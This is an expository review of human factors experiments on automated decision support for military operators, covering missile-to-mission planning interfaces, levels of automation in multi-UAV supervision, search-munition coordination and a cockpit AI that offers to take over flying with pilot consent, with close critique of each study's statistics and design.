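In this task, the operator pairs missions, which are strikes that planners have prepared in advance, with missiles that can fly them. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) describes a version of the task with two hard constraints, which every pairing must meet. The missile must carry the navigation equipment that the mission needs, which may be GPS, DSMAC (a system that compares the ground near the target with a stored image), or both. It must also have the right type of warhead, either penetrating, unitary (a single explosive charge) or submunition (many small bomblets).

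Soft constraints make one permissible plan better than another. Missions have high, medium or low priority, and because there are more missions than missiles, some missions cannot be assigned one. Missiles differ in "firing rate", the probability of hitting the target, and in "days to port", the number of days until their ship is due back in harbor. Operators should prefer missiles with a high firing rate and few days to port, the latter presumably because a ship about to go home has less use for its missiles.

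An invented strike with four missions and three missiles shows how the two kinds of constraint work together.

| Mission | Priority | Navigation needed | Warhead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | GPS | Unitary |
| B | Medium | GPS | Unitary |
| C | Low | GPS and DSMAC | Penetrating |
| D | Low | GPS | Unitary |

| Missile | Navigation equipment | Warhead | Firing rate | Days to port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
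| 1 | GPS | Unitary | 75% | 12 |
| 2 | GPS and DSMAC | Unitary | 90% | 4 |
| 3 | GPS and DSMAC | Penetrating | 85% | 8 |

Suppose the software takes the missions in order of priority and gives each one the first compatible missile on the list. Mission A gets missile 1, mission B gets missile 2, and mission C gets missile 3, the only one with a penetrating warhead. Nothing is left for mission D. The plan breaks no hard constraint, but the most important mission has the least reliable missile.

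An operator who notices this can swap missiles 1 and 2. One way to measure the improvement is to multiply each missile's firing rate by a weight for its mission's priority, then add the results. Boussemart and colleagues used weights of 60, 30 and 10 for high, medium and low priority in their own scoring. With those weights, the software's plan scores 60 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.85, or 80.5, and the swapped plan scores 60 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.85, or 85. Days to port doesn't affect this choice, because both plans fire the same three missiles from the same ships.

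The hard constraints leave only six ways to use all three missiles here, and a person could compare them in a minute or two. But there are more than 3.6 million ways to match ten missiles to ten missions if every missile can fly every mission. When the score is a simple weighted sum, standard algorithms can find the best match without trying them all. The software in these experiments instead used a heuristic, which quickly finds a workable match but may miss the best one, so the operator had room to improve on the result.

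### Three ways to build a plan

With the first interface, the operator matched missiles to missions by hand, using tables that listed every characteristic of both. The software could sort the tables, warn of incompatible pairings, and summarize which missions already had a missile. Cummings and Bruni scored this interface (2, 1, 2) on HACT, the taxonomy that rates separately who paces the planning, who generates the options, and who decides.

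The second interface kept those tables and added a function called Automatch. The operator chose search criteria and ranked them by importance, and the software used them to search for a match. The operator could accept the result, change it by hand, or revise the criteria and search again. Cummings and Bruni scored plan generation as an equal partnership between operator and software, which made the interface (2, 0, 2).

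In the invented strike, an operator using Automatch can fix the software's plan by swapping the missiles by hand, or by adding firing rate to the criteria and searching again, after which the software should give missile 2 to mission A. Changing the criteria is more powerful in a large strike because it can correct the same fault in many pairings at once. But the operator has to recognize the general fault to do this, while a swap requires noticing only one bad pairing.

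The third interface replaced the tables with a graphical display. It also had an Automatch button, but the operator could choose from only a few criteria and mainly explored how changes would affect a plan the software had already produced. The software therefore did most of the generating, and the score was (2, −1, 2).

In all three cases, the operator controlled the pace, and no plan could take effect without the operator's approval. Only the generator score differed.

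### Results with Navy personnel

Participants performed best with the manual tables and the tables with Automatch, and performance on these two interfaces did not differ significantly (p = .119). They performed significantly worse with the third interface than with either the manual tables (p = .011) or the tables with Automatch (p = .031). The participants were the kind of people who might use such a tool in service, so the results are more relevant to the Navy than results from students would be.

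The experiment did not detect a difference between the first two interfaces, manual and shared planning (p = .119), but that does not mean they are equally good. Twenty people is a small sample for this comparison. Even if all 20 had used both interfaces, the experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The experiment could easily have missed a smaller benefit or drawback from Automatch.

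The lack of benefit from Automatch is still surprising. The second interface included everything in the first, so operators who disliked Automatch could ignore it and lose only some screen space. If the search had been very helpful, performance should have risen. Perhaps operators rarely used it, or spent as much time checking and repairing its plans as they would have spent making their own. Even a good heuristic might add little if the strike is small enough for a trained person to plan well by hand. We can't tell from the overall scores which explanation is right, which is one reason to record operators' actions as well as their performance.

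The third interface's poor result has more statistical support, but the support is stronger in one comparison than in the other. Making three comparisons raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. The Bonferroni correction, which is common and rather strict, divides the usual threshold of .05 by the number of comparisons, giving about .017 here. If the reported p-values are uncorrected, the third interface's disadvantage against manual tables is significant at the stricter threshold, but its disadvantage against the tables with Automatch is not. The comparison with Automatch is more informative because both interfaces had an automated search and differed in how far the operator could steer it.

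### Automation-led planning or a poorer display

Cummings and Bruni attributed the loss to the generator role because they had held the other two HACT scores constant. Performance dropped when the software led the planning, but not when the operator led it or shared it equally. This fits their earlier argument that people contribute most while options are still being developed. They acknowledged that trust and the design of the display probably affected the results too.

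The change in display is a serious alternative explanation for operators' worse performance with the third interface. That interface replaced the second's tables with a graphical summary and offered fewer search criteria. Keeping two HACT scores constant does not control for differences that HACT leaves out. If operators did worse because they could no longer see each missile's warhead and firing rate, the remedy would be to restore those details, and the software could still do most of the planning.

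Comments from military personnel give this explanation some support. In their chapter on network-centric operations, Cummings and colleagues report that users generally agreed that a table display for matching missiles to missions took too much work. Users also felt that a graphical display gave too little detail for them to fully understand the problem. These were preliminary opinions, not measurements of performance, but they point to a fault that would make any plan harder to judge, whether a person or a computer had produced it.

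In *Measuring the effectiveness of an overview display for the mission to launch*, Gushing, Allen and Guerlain (2004) tested a tool for assigning Tomahawk missions to the ships and submarines that launch them. They trained each of 32 undergraduates on one of two versions, which differed only in whether they included a high-level overview display. Students with the overview made assignments faster and rated their own situation awareness higher. The speed result is firmer because the awareness scores were self-ratings.

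The overview helped, so those results do not suggest that graphical summaries are harmful. The results may differ because the students had the overview along with their assignment tool, while the Navy personnel using the third interface had a graphical display instead of the tables. An operator can use a summary to find the part of a plan that needs attention, then check the details to see what is wrong. With only the summary, the operator may see that a high-priority mission has a poor match but not know which missile would be better.

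The two explanations also overlap. An operator who cannot see the missiles' characteristics can do little to generate a plan, so removing those details shifts work toward the software even if the search function stays the same. This partly explains the third interface's generator score of −1. But a designer still needs to know which change hurt performance, because adding search criteria and restoring the tables are different fixes.

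An experiment with four interfaces could test whether limited steering or the graphical display caused the loss. Two interfaces would use tables and two would use the graphical display, with one of each type offering the full set of search criteria and the other only a few. If limited steering caused the loss, operators with few criteria would do worse even with tables. If the display caused it, operators with the graphical version would do worse even with the full set. Both changes might matter, or having few criteria might do harm only when operators cannot see the details. Cummings and Bruni's three interfaces cover only two of the four combinations, full criteria with tables and few criteria with graphics, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

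### No clear winner across several measures

In the journal paper, *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) are more cautious about which design is best. They compare three forms of collaboration on a mission-planning task using several measures and conclude that none is clearly dominant. This is compatible with the third interface's poor performance, because one design can be worst on one measure without another being best on all of them.

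A design dominates its rivals if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The performance scores could not establish that, because they did not distinguish the manual tables from the tables with Automatch. Workload also complicates the choice, since the table display gave military users the detail they wanted but they found it too laborious. Someone who has to plan a strike while doing several other things might reasonably choose an interface that produces slightly worse plans with much less effort.

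Cummings and Bruni therefore recommend weighing drawbacks against benefits. They name three considerations: reducing workload, maximizing mission performance, and conforming to the intended design. The last seems to mean how far operators use the tool as its designers intended, and it affects how to interpret an experiment. If an operator ignores Automatch and fills in the tables by hand, the score for the second interface measures manual planning.

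How to weigh match quality against effort depends on the situation. A planner with an hour and a dozen valuable missiles can use a laborious method to get a slightly better match. With only five minutes, the same planner may do worse with that method than with one that quickly produces an acceptable match. The 2010 conclusion is more useful as advice about choosing a tool than as a ranking of the three. It also weakens the general claim that equal sharing is ideal, since the shared interface had no established advantage over manual planning, even on performance.

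### Reading strategies from mouse clicks

The MIT researchers developed a method called Tracking Resource Allocation Cognitive Strategies (TRACS) to examine how operators reached their plans, which cannot be determined from a final score. Two operators can submit the same match even if one built it pairing by pairing and the other pressed a button and approved the result. TRACS reconstructs an operator's steps after the session from a log of their on-screen actions.

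Bruni, Marquez and colleagues (2006), in *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization*, applied TRACS to strike planning and to planning routes for astronauts crossing the Moon. In both tasks, a person worked with software to minimize a quantity that depended on many variables. They found clear patterns of behavior that they could relate to performance. Because the method worked on two rather different tasks, it may be useful beyond missile planning.

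Boussemart and colleagues used a version called TRACS2.5D, which takes mouse actions in groups of three. A program classifies each group by the type of activity and the level of detail of the information involved. For example, moving the pointer over several rows of missiles without choosing any might count as browsing, while checking the status of a single pairing would be a different activity at a finer level of detail. Researchers can then treat a session as a sequence of activities and look for recurring combinations.

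Boussemart and colleagues identified three such combinations in their data:

- browse, evaluate, select
- browse, select, create a match
- select a search criterion, call Automatch, evaluate the match

Together these made up about 85% of all interactions. The first two belong mostly to planning by hand, though browsing and selecting could also be part of checking a plan the software had made. The third is the clearest sign that someone was using the search.

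Clicks are an uncertain guide to what an operator is thinking. An operator who studies a table for 20 seconds without touching the mouse may be comparing the missiles carefully or may have lost track of the problem, and the log looks much the same in both cases. An operator who runs Automatch and then looks at the result may be checking it thoroughly or just glancing at it. TRACS is best at showing which tools people used and in what order, and the researchers also asked participants afterward what they had been trying to do.

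### New priorities with 90 seconds left

Boussemart and colleagues wanted to know whether people rely more on automation when time is short. Earlier research had found that people under time pressure work faster, focus on the information that seems most important, or ignore some information. They may also use a familiar method even when it no longer suits the problem. Any of these tendencies could make a button that produces a complete plan attractive.

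The researchers recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analyzed data from 16 because software faults spoiled the other two sessions. Participants used an interface called StrikeView, where they could match missiles to missions by hand or with Automatch. A time bar showed how long they had left, and a message box could deliver new orders. They trained until they said they felt ready. The experimenters told them that Automatch would always give a correct plan (one that met the hard constraints), but probably not the best one. Each participant received $10, and the best performer would win a $60 gift certificate.

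Every participant completed two scenarios. In the low-pressure scenario, they had five minutes to match the missiles, which had been comfortable in pilot tests. The high-pressure scenario began the same way, but after three and a half minutes, a message from Central Command made the low-priority missions high-priority and vice versa. Participants then had a minute and a half to replan. Nine participants started with the low-pressure scenario and seven with the high-pressure one.

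In the invented strike, this message would make mission A the least important and mission D, which had no missile, one of the most important. An operator who had already improved the software's plan would need to make only one change, moving missile 2 from mission A to mission D. With dozens of missions, the operator would first have to find out which pairings still made sense.

Participants were more likely to call Automatch in the high-pressure scenario (p = .01). The researchers grouped them by whether they had called it never, once, or at least twice, and estimated that high pressure doubled the odds of more frequent use (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). If 40% of people would call Automatch at least once in the low-pressure scenario, doubling the odds would raise the figure to about 57%, not 80%. Across the confidence interval, the figure would range from about 44% to 70%.

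During the first three and a half minutes, when the two scenarios made similar demands, automation use did not differ significantly. Boussemart and colleagues concluded that the later pressure had caused the increase, and that one scenario had not simply been harder than the other.

But the message gave participants a second problem to solve as well as less time. In the low-pressure scenario, a participant could call Automatch once, refine the result and finish. In the high-pressure scenario, the same participant might call it once for the original orders and again for the new ones, without relying on it more heavily for either plan. The experiment therefore shows that people used the software more when they had to replan in a hurry, but not how much of the increase came from the hurry. A third scenario, with the same reversal but five minutes to respond, would have helped to separate the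 two effects.

Other research makes an effect of time pressure plausible. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the time available and the reliability of an aid in a simulated UAV target-detection task. People with less time were more likely to depend on the aid's recommendations, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and reduced it when reliability was low. Such harm could not be seen as clearly with StrikeView, because its search never broke a hard constraint. At worst, participants who accepted its plan got a mediocre match.

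### No detected change in strategy or overall performance

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the two scenarios. The score combined the share of missions that had a missile, weighted by priority, with the firing rates and days to port of the missiles the participant had used. Boussemart and colleagues offer two explanations. The pressure may have been too mild to hurt performance, or the extra use of automation may have made up for the harm. The second explanation would support the use of automated planners, but testing it requires a comparison with people who face the same reversal without Automatch. A simpler possibility is that performance changed by too little for an experiment with only 16 participants to detect.

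The click patterns did not change significantly either, whether the researchers compared scenarios or phases within a scenario. One of the three patterns includes calling Automatch, and the number of calls had gone up, but this probably had little effect on the totals because a session contains many mouse actions and only a few calls. The researchers had also chosen the three patterns because they occurred so often, and patterns common to most sessions are unlikely to reveal an unusual response to a crisis.

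An unchanged pattern could also mean different things for different people. Someone who calmly applies a sound method to the new orders will produce much the same sequence as before, and so will someone who is too flustered to try anything else. The second explanation fits several participants, who said afterward that they realized they should have used the automation when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think straight.

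Boussemart and colleagues suspected that participants had too little training. They report that people did better in their second scenario, as if the first had been extra practice. Their statistics support this less clearly than they suggest. Performance in the first three and a half minutes depended significantly on the order of the scenarios (p = .04), but they define order as which scenario a person received first, so this effect means that one group did better than the other across both scenarios. Improvement from the first scenario to the second would appear as an interaction between order and time pressure, which was not significant.

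More training might still have affected the results, given what participants said about the moment the orders changed. People who had already experienced one reversal would probably have been better prepared for another. The researchers also point out that trained Navy strike planners might behave differently. But training that pushes people toward Automatch would decide in advance what the experiment was meant to measure.

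### Refusing the search, accepting it and editing its plan

Some participants would not use Automatch. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm, especially one the experimenters had described as less than optimal, and they usually thought they could do better by hand. Most of them said learning how the function worked was not worth the effort, which was not unreasonable given that they had five minutes and a manageable problem.

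The reversal seemed to give these people the most trouble. They had been looking for the best possible match under one set of priorities and had to rethink the whole search with 90 seconds left. This comes from the experimenters' observations rather than the statistical analysis, so it needs further research to establish. It suggests that the value of an automated planner can change during a mission. Learning to use the planner may look like a waste of time until the orders change, when there is no longer time to learn it.

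A very experienced US Air Force officer took the opposite approach. He was used to designing flight plans with a computer and accepted an imperfect plan if it was good enough. Participants like him worked much the same way after the reversal because they could produce a new plan immediately. They still tried to improve on the software's match, but made little progress because they had spent less time with the data and usually did not know it well. Layton and colleagues had seen something similar in airline pilots who accepted computer-generated routes.

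The participant with the best score in the high-pressure scenario said he trusted the algorithm and considered its plans good enough. When the new orders arrived, he ran the search again and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. That put him ahead of both those who had accepted the software's plan unchanged and those who had tried to rebuild theirs by hand.

The invented strike shows how such a small change could help. After the reversal, the same simple search would start with the newly important missions, C and D. Mission C would again get missile 3. Mission D would get missile 1, the first compatible one on the list, and mission B would get missile 2. Swapping missiles 1 and 2 would then give the more reliable missile to the more important mission, as it did under the original orders. The search does most of the matching in a moment, and the operator spends the remaining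 time on a fault that the search was not designed to detect.

One person's success is weak evidence for a general method. He may have been unusually good at the task, and others may have tried the same approach and chosen a worse swap. His advantage also depended on the software's limitations, because a search that fully accounted for firing rate could have found the better pairing by itself. To improve on that search, an operator would need information missing from the software's data, such as a report that a ship was about to leave its launch position.

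## Levels of automation in simulated control of several UAVs

Operators in the strike-planning experiments had to approve a plan before it took effect. Researchers studying UAVs have also tried management by exception, in which the software acts unless the operator stops it, usually in simulations where one person supervises up to four aircraft. The results of an early experiment favored management by consent, in which the software waits for approval. In a later and more detailed experiment, operators did worst with the display closest to management by consent. The two experiments are hard to compare because the software did different jobs in each.

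### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) describe the early experiment in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve participants looked for targets with one, two or four simulated UAVs under manual control, management by consent, and management by exception. Some participants had a decision aid that was always correct and others had one that was correct 95% of the time, but they were not told which they had.

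Participants performed best under management by consent. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Cummings and Mitchell, reports that participants' situation awareness was also highest at that level. Perhaps approving each action kept them informed without making them work everything out themselves. But the difference disappeared in a follow-up that Ruff, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues presented in 2004.

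Cummings and Mitchell objected that both studies applied one level of automation to everything the aircraft did, from staying in the air to carrying out the mission. Operators might have done better because they no longer had to steer, rather than because the automation asked for their approval. To avoid this problem, Cummings and Mitchell kept flight control automatic and navigation support constant in their simulation, and varied only the help with the mission schedule.

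### Four displays for one schedule

In the Multi-Aerial Unmanned Vehicle Experiment (MAUVE) simulation, one operator supervised four UAVs attacking enemy air defenses. The aircraft started the 30-minute mission with complete routes and 19 targets between them. At each target, the operator had a 10-second window to arm the weapon and another 20 seconds to fire it. The plan was disrupted when new threats appeared, commanders added or removed tasks, or an aircraft had to return to base. The easier scenario had 7 of these disruptions and the harder one had 13, some of them in groups of two or three within a minute.

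Operators could edit the plan by rerouting an aircraft or by adding or removing targets. They could also request a later attack time, but this needed outside approval because other forces were relying on the original times. Approval was more likely the earlier the operator asked, ranging from almost certain 15 minutes ahead to impossible at the last moment.

Twelve people took part, including students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty military personnel. Three used each of the four displays, and everyone completed both scenarios.

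| Display | Approximate level | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 1 | Listed attack windows, arrival times and the next expected action in a table | Replanned, armed and fired |
| Passive | 2 | Showed the same information on a color-coded timeline | Replanned, armed and fired |
| Active | 4 | Added warnings of busy periods to the timeline and recommended delays | Followed or ignored the recommendations, replanned, armed and fired |
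| Super-active | 6 | Added automatic arming and firing to the timeline, with up to 30 seconds for a veto | Replanned, and vetoed arming or firing if necessary |

The super-active display (level 6) automated firing but left out the recommendations that the active display (level 4) gave. Its users still had to replan the mission themselves, as users of the other displays did. The four displays therefore differed in the kind of help they offered as well as the amount.

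In the easier scenario, scores did not differ significantly between displays. Scores dropped in the harder scenario, and the operators with the active display did worst. Cummings and Mitchell report that this group scored significantly lower than all the others. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives a fuller account, and its statistics support a narrower claim. The active group scored significantly lower than the super-active group (p = .032), but the manual and passive groups did not differ significantly from either. The overall effect of the display fell short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .076).

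With only three people per display, one weak performer could also greatly lower a group's average. The experiment produced no evidence of the benefit the researchers had expected from recommendations, and some evidence of harm.

### Recommendations that made more work

The active software searched the schedule for periods when several UAVs would need attention at once. It highlighted these periods by dimming the rest of the timeline and recommended delaying a target to spread out the work. But it handled each clash separately, without assessing which attack mattered more to the mission or whether delaying one would cause problems later.

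Suppose it is 12:08, and UAVs 1 and 3 are both due to fire at 12:20. The software highlights the clash and recommends a delay. The operator requests one for UAV 3 and learns the new time, 12:24, only after the request is granted. UAV 3 will now reach its next target late, and its new attack time coincides with an attack by UAV 2. The display highlights the new clash, so the operator makes another request. Meanwhile, UAV 4 has reached its target, and its 20 seconds for firing are running out.

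In the harder scenario, operators made an average of 27 requests with the active display, or nearly one a minute, compared with 5 with the manual table and between 12 and 16 with the other two displays. Mitchell and colleagues observed that users of the manual table asked for a delay only when they were about to miss a deadline. Comparing the schedules of several aircraft in a table was difficult, so these operators mostly dealt with the next few minutes and left later clashes alone, which was reasonable when the plan kept changing.

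The possibility of a delay encouraged two mistakes. Operators who wanted a particular delay often kept asking until the last moment, when they had almost no chance of getting it, instead of giving up the target and protecting the rest of the schedule. They also gave too much weight to warnings about later clashes. A clash predicted for the next five minutes was very likely to happen, and one 10 to 15 minutes away was much less likely, but the display highlighted both the same way. Participants knew that the later predictions were less reliable, but treated them all alike when they were busy.

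Users of the passive and active displays also tended to watch the timeline and neglect the map. They flew aircraft straight through threat areas, and sometimes tried to fire because the timeline showed an attack was due, although the UAV was circling a different target. Users of the manual table had to compare its times with a clock on the map screen, so they constantly looked back and forth.

This explanation of the active group's low scores depends heavily on what the experimenters observed. The statistical evidence that the group made more requests for delays is weak (p = .065), and falling behind could have caused the requests, since an operator about to miss deadlines has more reason to ask for delays. To find out whether requests lower scores, researchers would have to vary what operators know when they make them.

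### Showing the effects of a delay

Brzezinski and Cummings (2006) took a similar approach in *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, removing the dimming from the timeline, marking only the targets involved in a clash, and adding a bar that showed whether a delay request had a low, medium or high chance of approval. They then tested a diagram called StarVis, which showed each UAV's schedule problems as triangles growing out of a rectangle. Triangles on the left stood for late arrivals and those on the right for clashes. Their height showed how many targets were involved, and their position showed the targets' priority.

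The diagram could also preview a delay before the operator requested it. In the local version, the operator could compare delays for one UAV but saw the effects only on that UAV. In the global version, the operator saw the combined effects of several decisions on all four UAVs but could not directly compare alternatives for a single decision. A third group had only the timeline. The 15 participants were students and young professionals without military experience.

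Participants with the local version scored higher than those with the timeline alone (p = .028) and those with the global version (p = .003). The global version was no better than no diagram (p = .482). The local group also had better situation awareness than the others, without a significant increase in workload. Brzezinski and Cummings concluded that participants could not take in everything the global diagram showed, while those with the local one quickly developed an effective way of using it.

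As replanning increased, both StarVis groups requested more delays and the timeline group requested fewer, although this pattern was only marginally significant (p = .053). This complicates the earlier account of delay requests, because the local StarVis group performed best. Frequent requests are therefore not harmful in themselves, but they probably become harmful when operators cannot see what a delay will do, or see so many effects that they take too long to choose.

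The researchers changed the highlighting and the approval information together and left new recommendations for a later phase, so the experiment can't show which part of the old active display caused the trouble. An operator might do well with a recommendation that came with a preview of its effects on one aircraft, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Automatic firing with a veto

In the first MAUVE experiment, the super-active group had the highest average score in the harder scenario, and its aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention. Part of this advantage is built in, since software that fires as soon as the conditions are right doesn't leave a UAV sitting over a target when the operator forgets to press a button. The result shows that automating a simple, urgent action can help a busy operator, but it provides little evidence about letting software choose the plan.

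The evidence on situation awareness has a similar problem. Cummings and Mitchell say the scores came from questions in a chat window, but Mitchell and colleagues report the same statistics as observer ratings. The researchers had dropped the chat measure because it disagreed with the ratings. Observers rated how well operators understood the current situation by how often the operators left UAVs under fire in threat areas and how long UAVs waited at targets unnoticed. They rated how well operators looked ahead by missed targets and the share of replanning events handled successfully.

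The super-active group did better on the first pair of ratings but not on the second. Operators with less to do may have had more time to watch the map, as the researchers thought. But the software also prevented some of the waiting at targets that would have lowered their ratings, so the group's apparent awareness was partly due to the software.

Eight times in the experiment, operators destroyed a target that commanders had removed from the mission, seven of them in the harder scenario. The manual group made this error most often, followed by the super-active group. Cummings and Mitchell saw possible automation bias in the super-active group, whose members may have let the software fire without checking the latest orders. The counts are too small to establish this, and the differences between displays were not significant (p = .878). The manual group had no automatic firing to trust, and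 its members may have been too busy to act on the new orders in time.

The way operators used the veto is also evidence against simple complacency. Super-active operators correctly canceled arming or firing 13 times but used the veto box for only 5 of these. For the other 8, they generally deleted the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues took this as a sign that the operators understood the problem. But the condition was not a pure test of management by exception, because operators who could edit the plan did not have to rely on a 30-second countdown.

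Automatic firing did not clearly reduce workload. Workload ratings were similar for all four displays. Users of the manual table replied to chat messages more slowly than users of the passive or active timeline, which suggests that they had less attention to spare, but the super-active group's reply times did not differ significantly from the manual group's. Mitchell and colleagues suspected that keeping track of the software itself took effort. They thought the passive timeline offered the best balance because its users performed reasonably well in both scenarios, had some of the lowest workload and destroyed few wrong targets.

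They also found that 63% of the waiting in the easier scenario and 72% in the harder one occurred because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed them. The exact shares are uncertain because this was the leftover category, which included any delay when the operator was not working on the aircraft and did not turn to it promptly after finishing with another. An operator who knew about a problem and deliberately put it off would count as unaware.

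Even so, automatic action does not seem to remove the limit on how many aircraft one person can supervise. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* estimates that waits caused by lost awareness cut that number by 36% under management by exception. Overloaded operators could do better by dropping some work than by trying to do everything. One overloaded MAUVE operator concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets.

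### Matching the levels of linked tasks

MAUVE varied the amount of automated help with one schedule. Gloria Calhoun and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied what happens when software gives different amounts of help with two linked tasks. They used a simulation described in *Adaptive Levels of Autonomy (ALOA) for UAV Supervisory Control*, which has separate automation settings for allocating tasks, planning routes, analyzing images and controlling weapons.

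*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes the experiments. In the first, participants supervised either one or three vehicles and planned routes at three levels of automation. They took longer at the high level because they spent time checking the software, which sometimes made mistakes. By contrast, students choosing Tomahawks were faster when the computer ranked the missiles for them. A recommendation saves time only if people can check it quickly or don't check it much, and a route takes more checking than a ranking of three or four missiles.

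In the next experiment, when new imaging tasks arrived, participants assigned them to UAVs and then rerouted the aircraft. Each step had either a low level of automation, in which participants made more of the selections, or a high level, in which the software made many of them. This gave four combinations.

| | Low automation for routing | High automation for routing |
|---|---|---|
| Low automation for allocation | Matched | Mixed |
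| High automation for allocation | Mixed | Matched |

Participants completed both steps faster when the levels matched. High automation also seemed to leave them more time for analyzing images, the most frequent task in the mission. Because participants had reported fairly low workload, the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Participants again performed better on several tasks when the levels matched. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the worse performance with mismatched levels to mode errors, in which people act on a mistaken idea of what the software is doing. For example, someone who has just let the software allocate the tasks may expect it to finish the routes too.

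This is a problem for designers who want to choose the best level of automation for each step separately, as Cummings and Guerlain did when they had software find the candidate missiles and left the choice to the operator. Their division might still work well, because finding and choosing are easy to tell apart. The Air Force results suggest that mixing levels has a drawback that tests of one step at a time would miss. The experiments used only a low and a high setting, so they do not show how far apart two levels can be before people get confused.

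The software's reliability mattered less when participants did more of the routing themselves. At the high level of automation, they could miss a routing error that came after a series of good routes. Participants at first only confirmed a route's parameters, so in a later experiment the researchers had them inspect the route on a map and decide whether it was suitable. This check was more realistic, but participants were still judging a finished route. Ruff and Calhoun do not report whether participants could repair a route they disliked, which would affect how much work a rejection created.

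### Changing the level during a mission

If people need more help when they are busy, software could provide it only then. The Air Force researchers tested this adaptive automation on the image-analysis task, raising or lowering the level of automation according to how well participants did on several tasks. Participants performed better on image analysis and other tasks than with a fixed level, and they preferred the adaptive version. However, the level rose more often than it fell, so people tended to stay at high levels, where complacency is more likely. The researchers then made it easier for the level to fall, and participants still analyzed images faster and more accurately than with a fixed level.

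The changes in automation level might themselves have helped by keeping people alert. Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, tested this by changing the level according to performance for one group and according to elapsed time for another. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. This casts doubt on the idea that the benefit came from the timing of the help, but with 24 participants the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The performance-based group also experienced significantly more changes. The researchers recommended a follow-up that would pair each person in one group with a person in the other and give both the same changes.

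Adaptive automation showed a clearer advantage in an Army-backed experiment. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes how participants supervised one UAV and one ground robot. They identified targets that the UAV found, rerouted the robot around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, they did everything themselves. In another, software took over target identification at a fixed point in the mission. In the adaptive condition, the software took over only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes.

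Both kinds of automation improved awareness and reduced workload compared with manual control, and participants noticed the most changes in the adaptive condition. However, the software helped with identifying targets, which gave participants more time to watch the map, and they still had to replan the robot's route themselves. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for taking work away from a busy operator than for any particular way of sharing a plan.

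Operators can also choose the level of automation themselves. When Air Force researchers allowed this, participants were slightly better at noticing unexpected changes than with adaptive automation, but slightly slower at analyzing images, probably because managing the settings took time. More extraverted participants tended to choose management by exception, and less extraverted ones management by consent. Ruff and Calhoun call the correlation very strong. If it holds up, different people may work best at different levels, which an average over all operators would not show.

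### Coordinating search munitions

A wide-area search munition, a cross between a UAV and a missile, flies around looking for targets and then attacks one. Several may need to strike at the same moment so that the enemy has no time to react to the first hit, and this is difficult for a person to time. Carretta, Warfield and Patzek (2009), in *Manual and Cooperative Control Mission Management Methods for Wide Area Search Munitions*, compared manual control with an automated planner that coordinated the attacks.

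The participants were 12 men, all civilian or military employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Each completed nine trials for every combination of control method (manual or with the planner) and number of munitions (4, 8 or 16). They identified the targets under both methods. Under manual control, they sent munitions one at a time, and each munition flew directly to its target. With the planner, they could request an attack time, and the software gave some munitions longer routes so that all the munitions would arrive together. The participants then authorized or canceled the attack. Carretta and colleagues do not describe any way to edit the planner's routes.

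The method made no significant difference to the number of high-priority targets hit, but it made a large difference to timing and workload, as these averages show. The times are presumably in seconds.

| Munitions | Method | Spread of attack times | Time to plan | Time from authorization to last attack | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Planner | 2.2 | 22 | 117 | 14 |
| 4 | Manual | 10.2 | 39 | 63 | 29 |
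| 8 | Planner | 1.5 | 36 | 125 | 15 |
| 8 | Manual | 17.6 | 61 | 66 | 39 |
| 16 | Planner | 9.1 | 70 | 148 | 21 |
| 16 | Manual | 27.4 | 105 | 75 | 51 |

Participants planned faster with the software and found the work much easier, especially with 16 munitions. The attacks took longer because munitions with short routes had to wait for the others. The planner is clearly useful for simultaneous attacks, but it would not help a commander who wanted the quickest possible strike on a single target.

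Manual control was at a disadvantage, however, because it gave participants no tools for timing an attack. Several suggested adding waypoints and timing points so that they could delay a munition. These tools might have helped them coordinate the attacks better, although setting a route for each of 16 munitions would have added to an already heavy workload. The experiment also could not expose brittleness in the planner, because the planner's goal matched the researchers' measure of success and nothing happened that would have made its plan a bad one. Under those conditions, an operator loses little by being able only to accept or refuse the plan.

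### Accepting an AI takeover in the cockpit

In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) return to the question of authority, using a flight simulator called STAR-SKY. The participant pilots one Rafale fighter and has to strike ground targets, refuel in flight, and avoid missiles and forbidden airspace. A drone supplies information, but the participant does not supervise a group of UAVs.

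The pilot study compared three arrangements. In the first, participants flew without assistance. In the second, they could switch on a simple autopilot for altitude and heading. In the third, an AI system recommended that it take over the flying for a while, and participants could accept or reject this. The simulator also has a mode in which the AI takes control automatically under preset conditions, but the published results do not include it.

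Average performance was 64% without assistance, 81% with the autopilot and 89% with the AI's recommendations. Participants missed 33%, 12.5% and 8% of their strikes, respectively. Their workload ratings fell from 14.4 to 13.4 and then 12.6 out of 20, and they reported feeling most alert with the AI.

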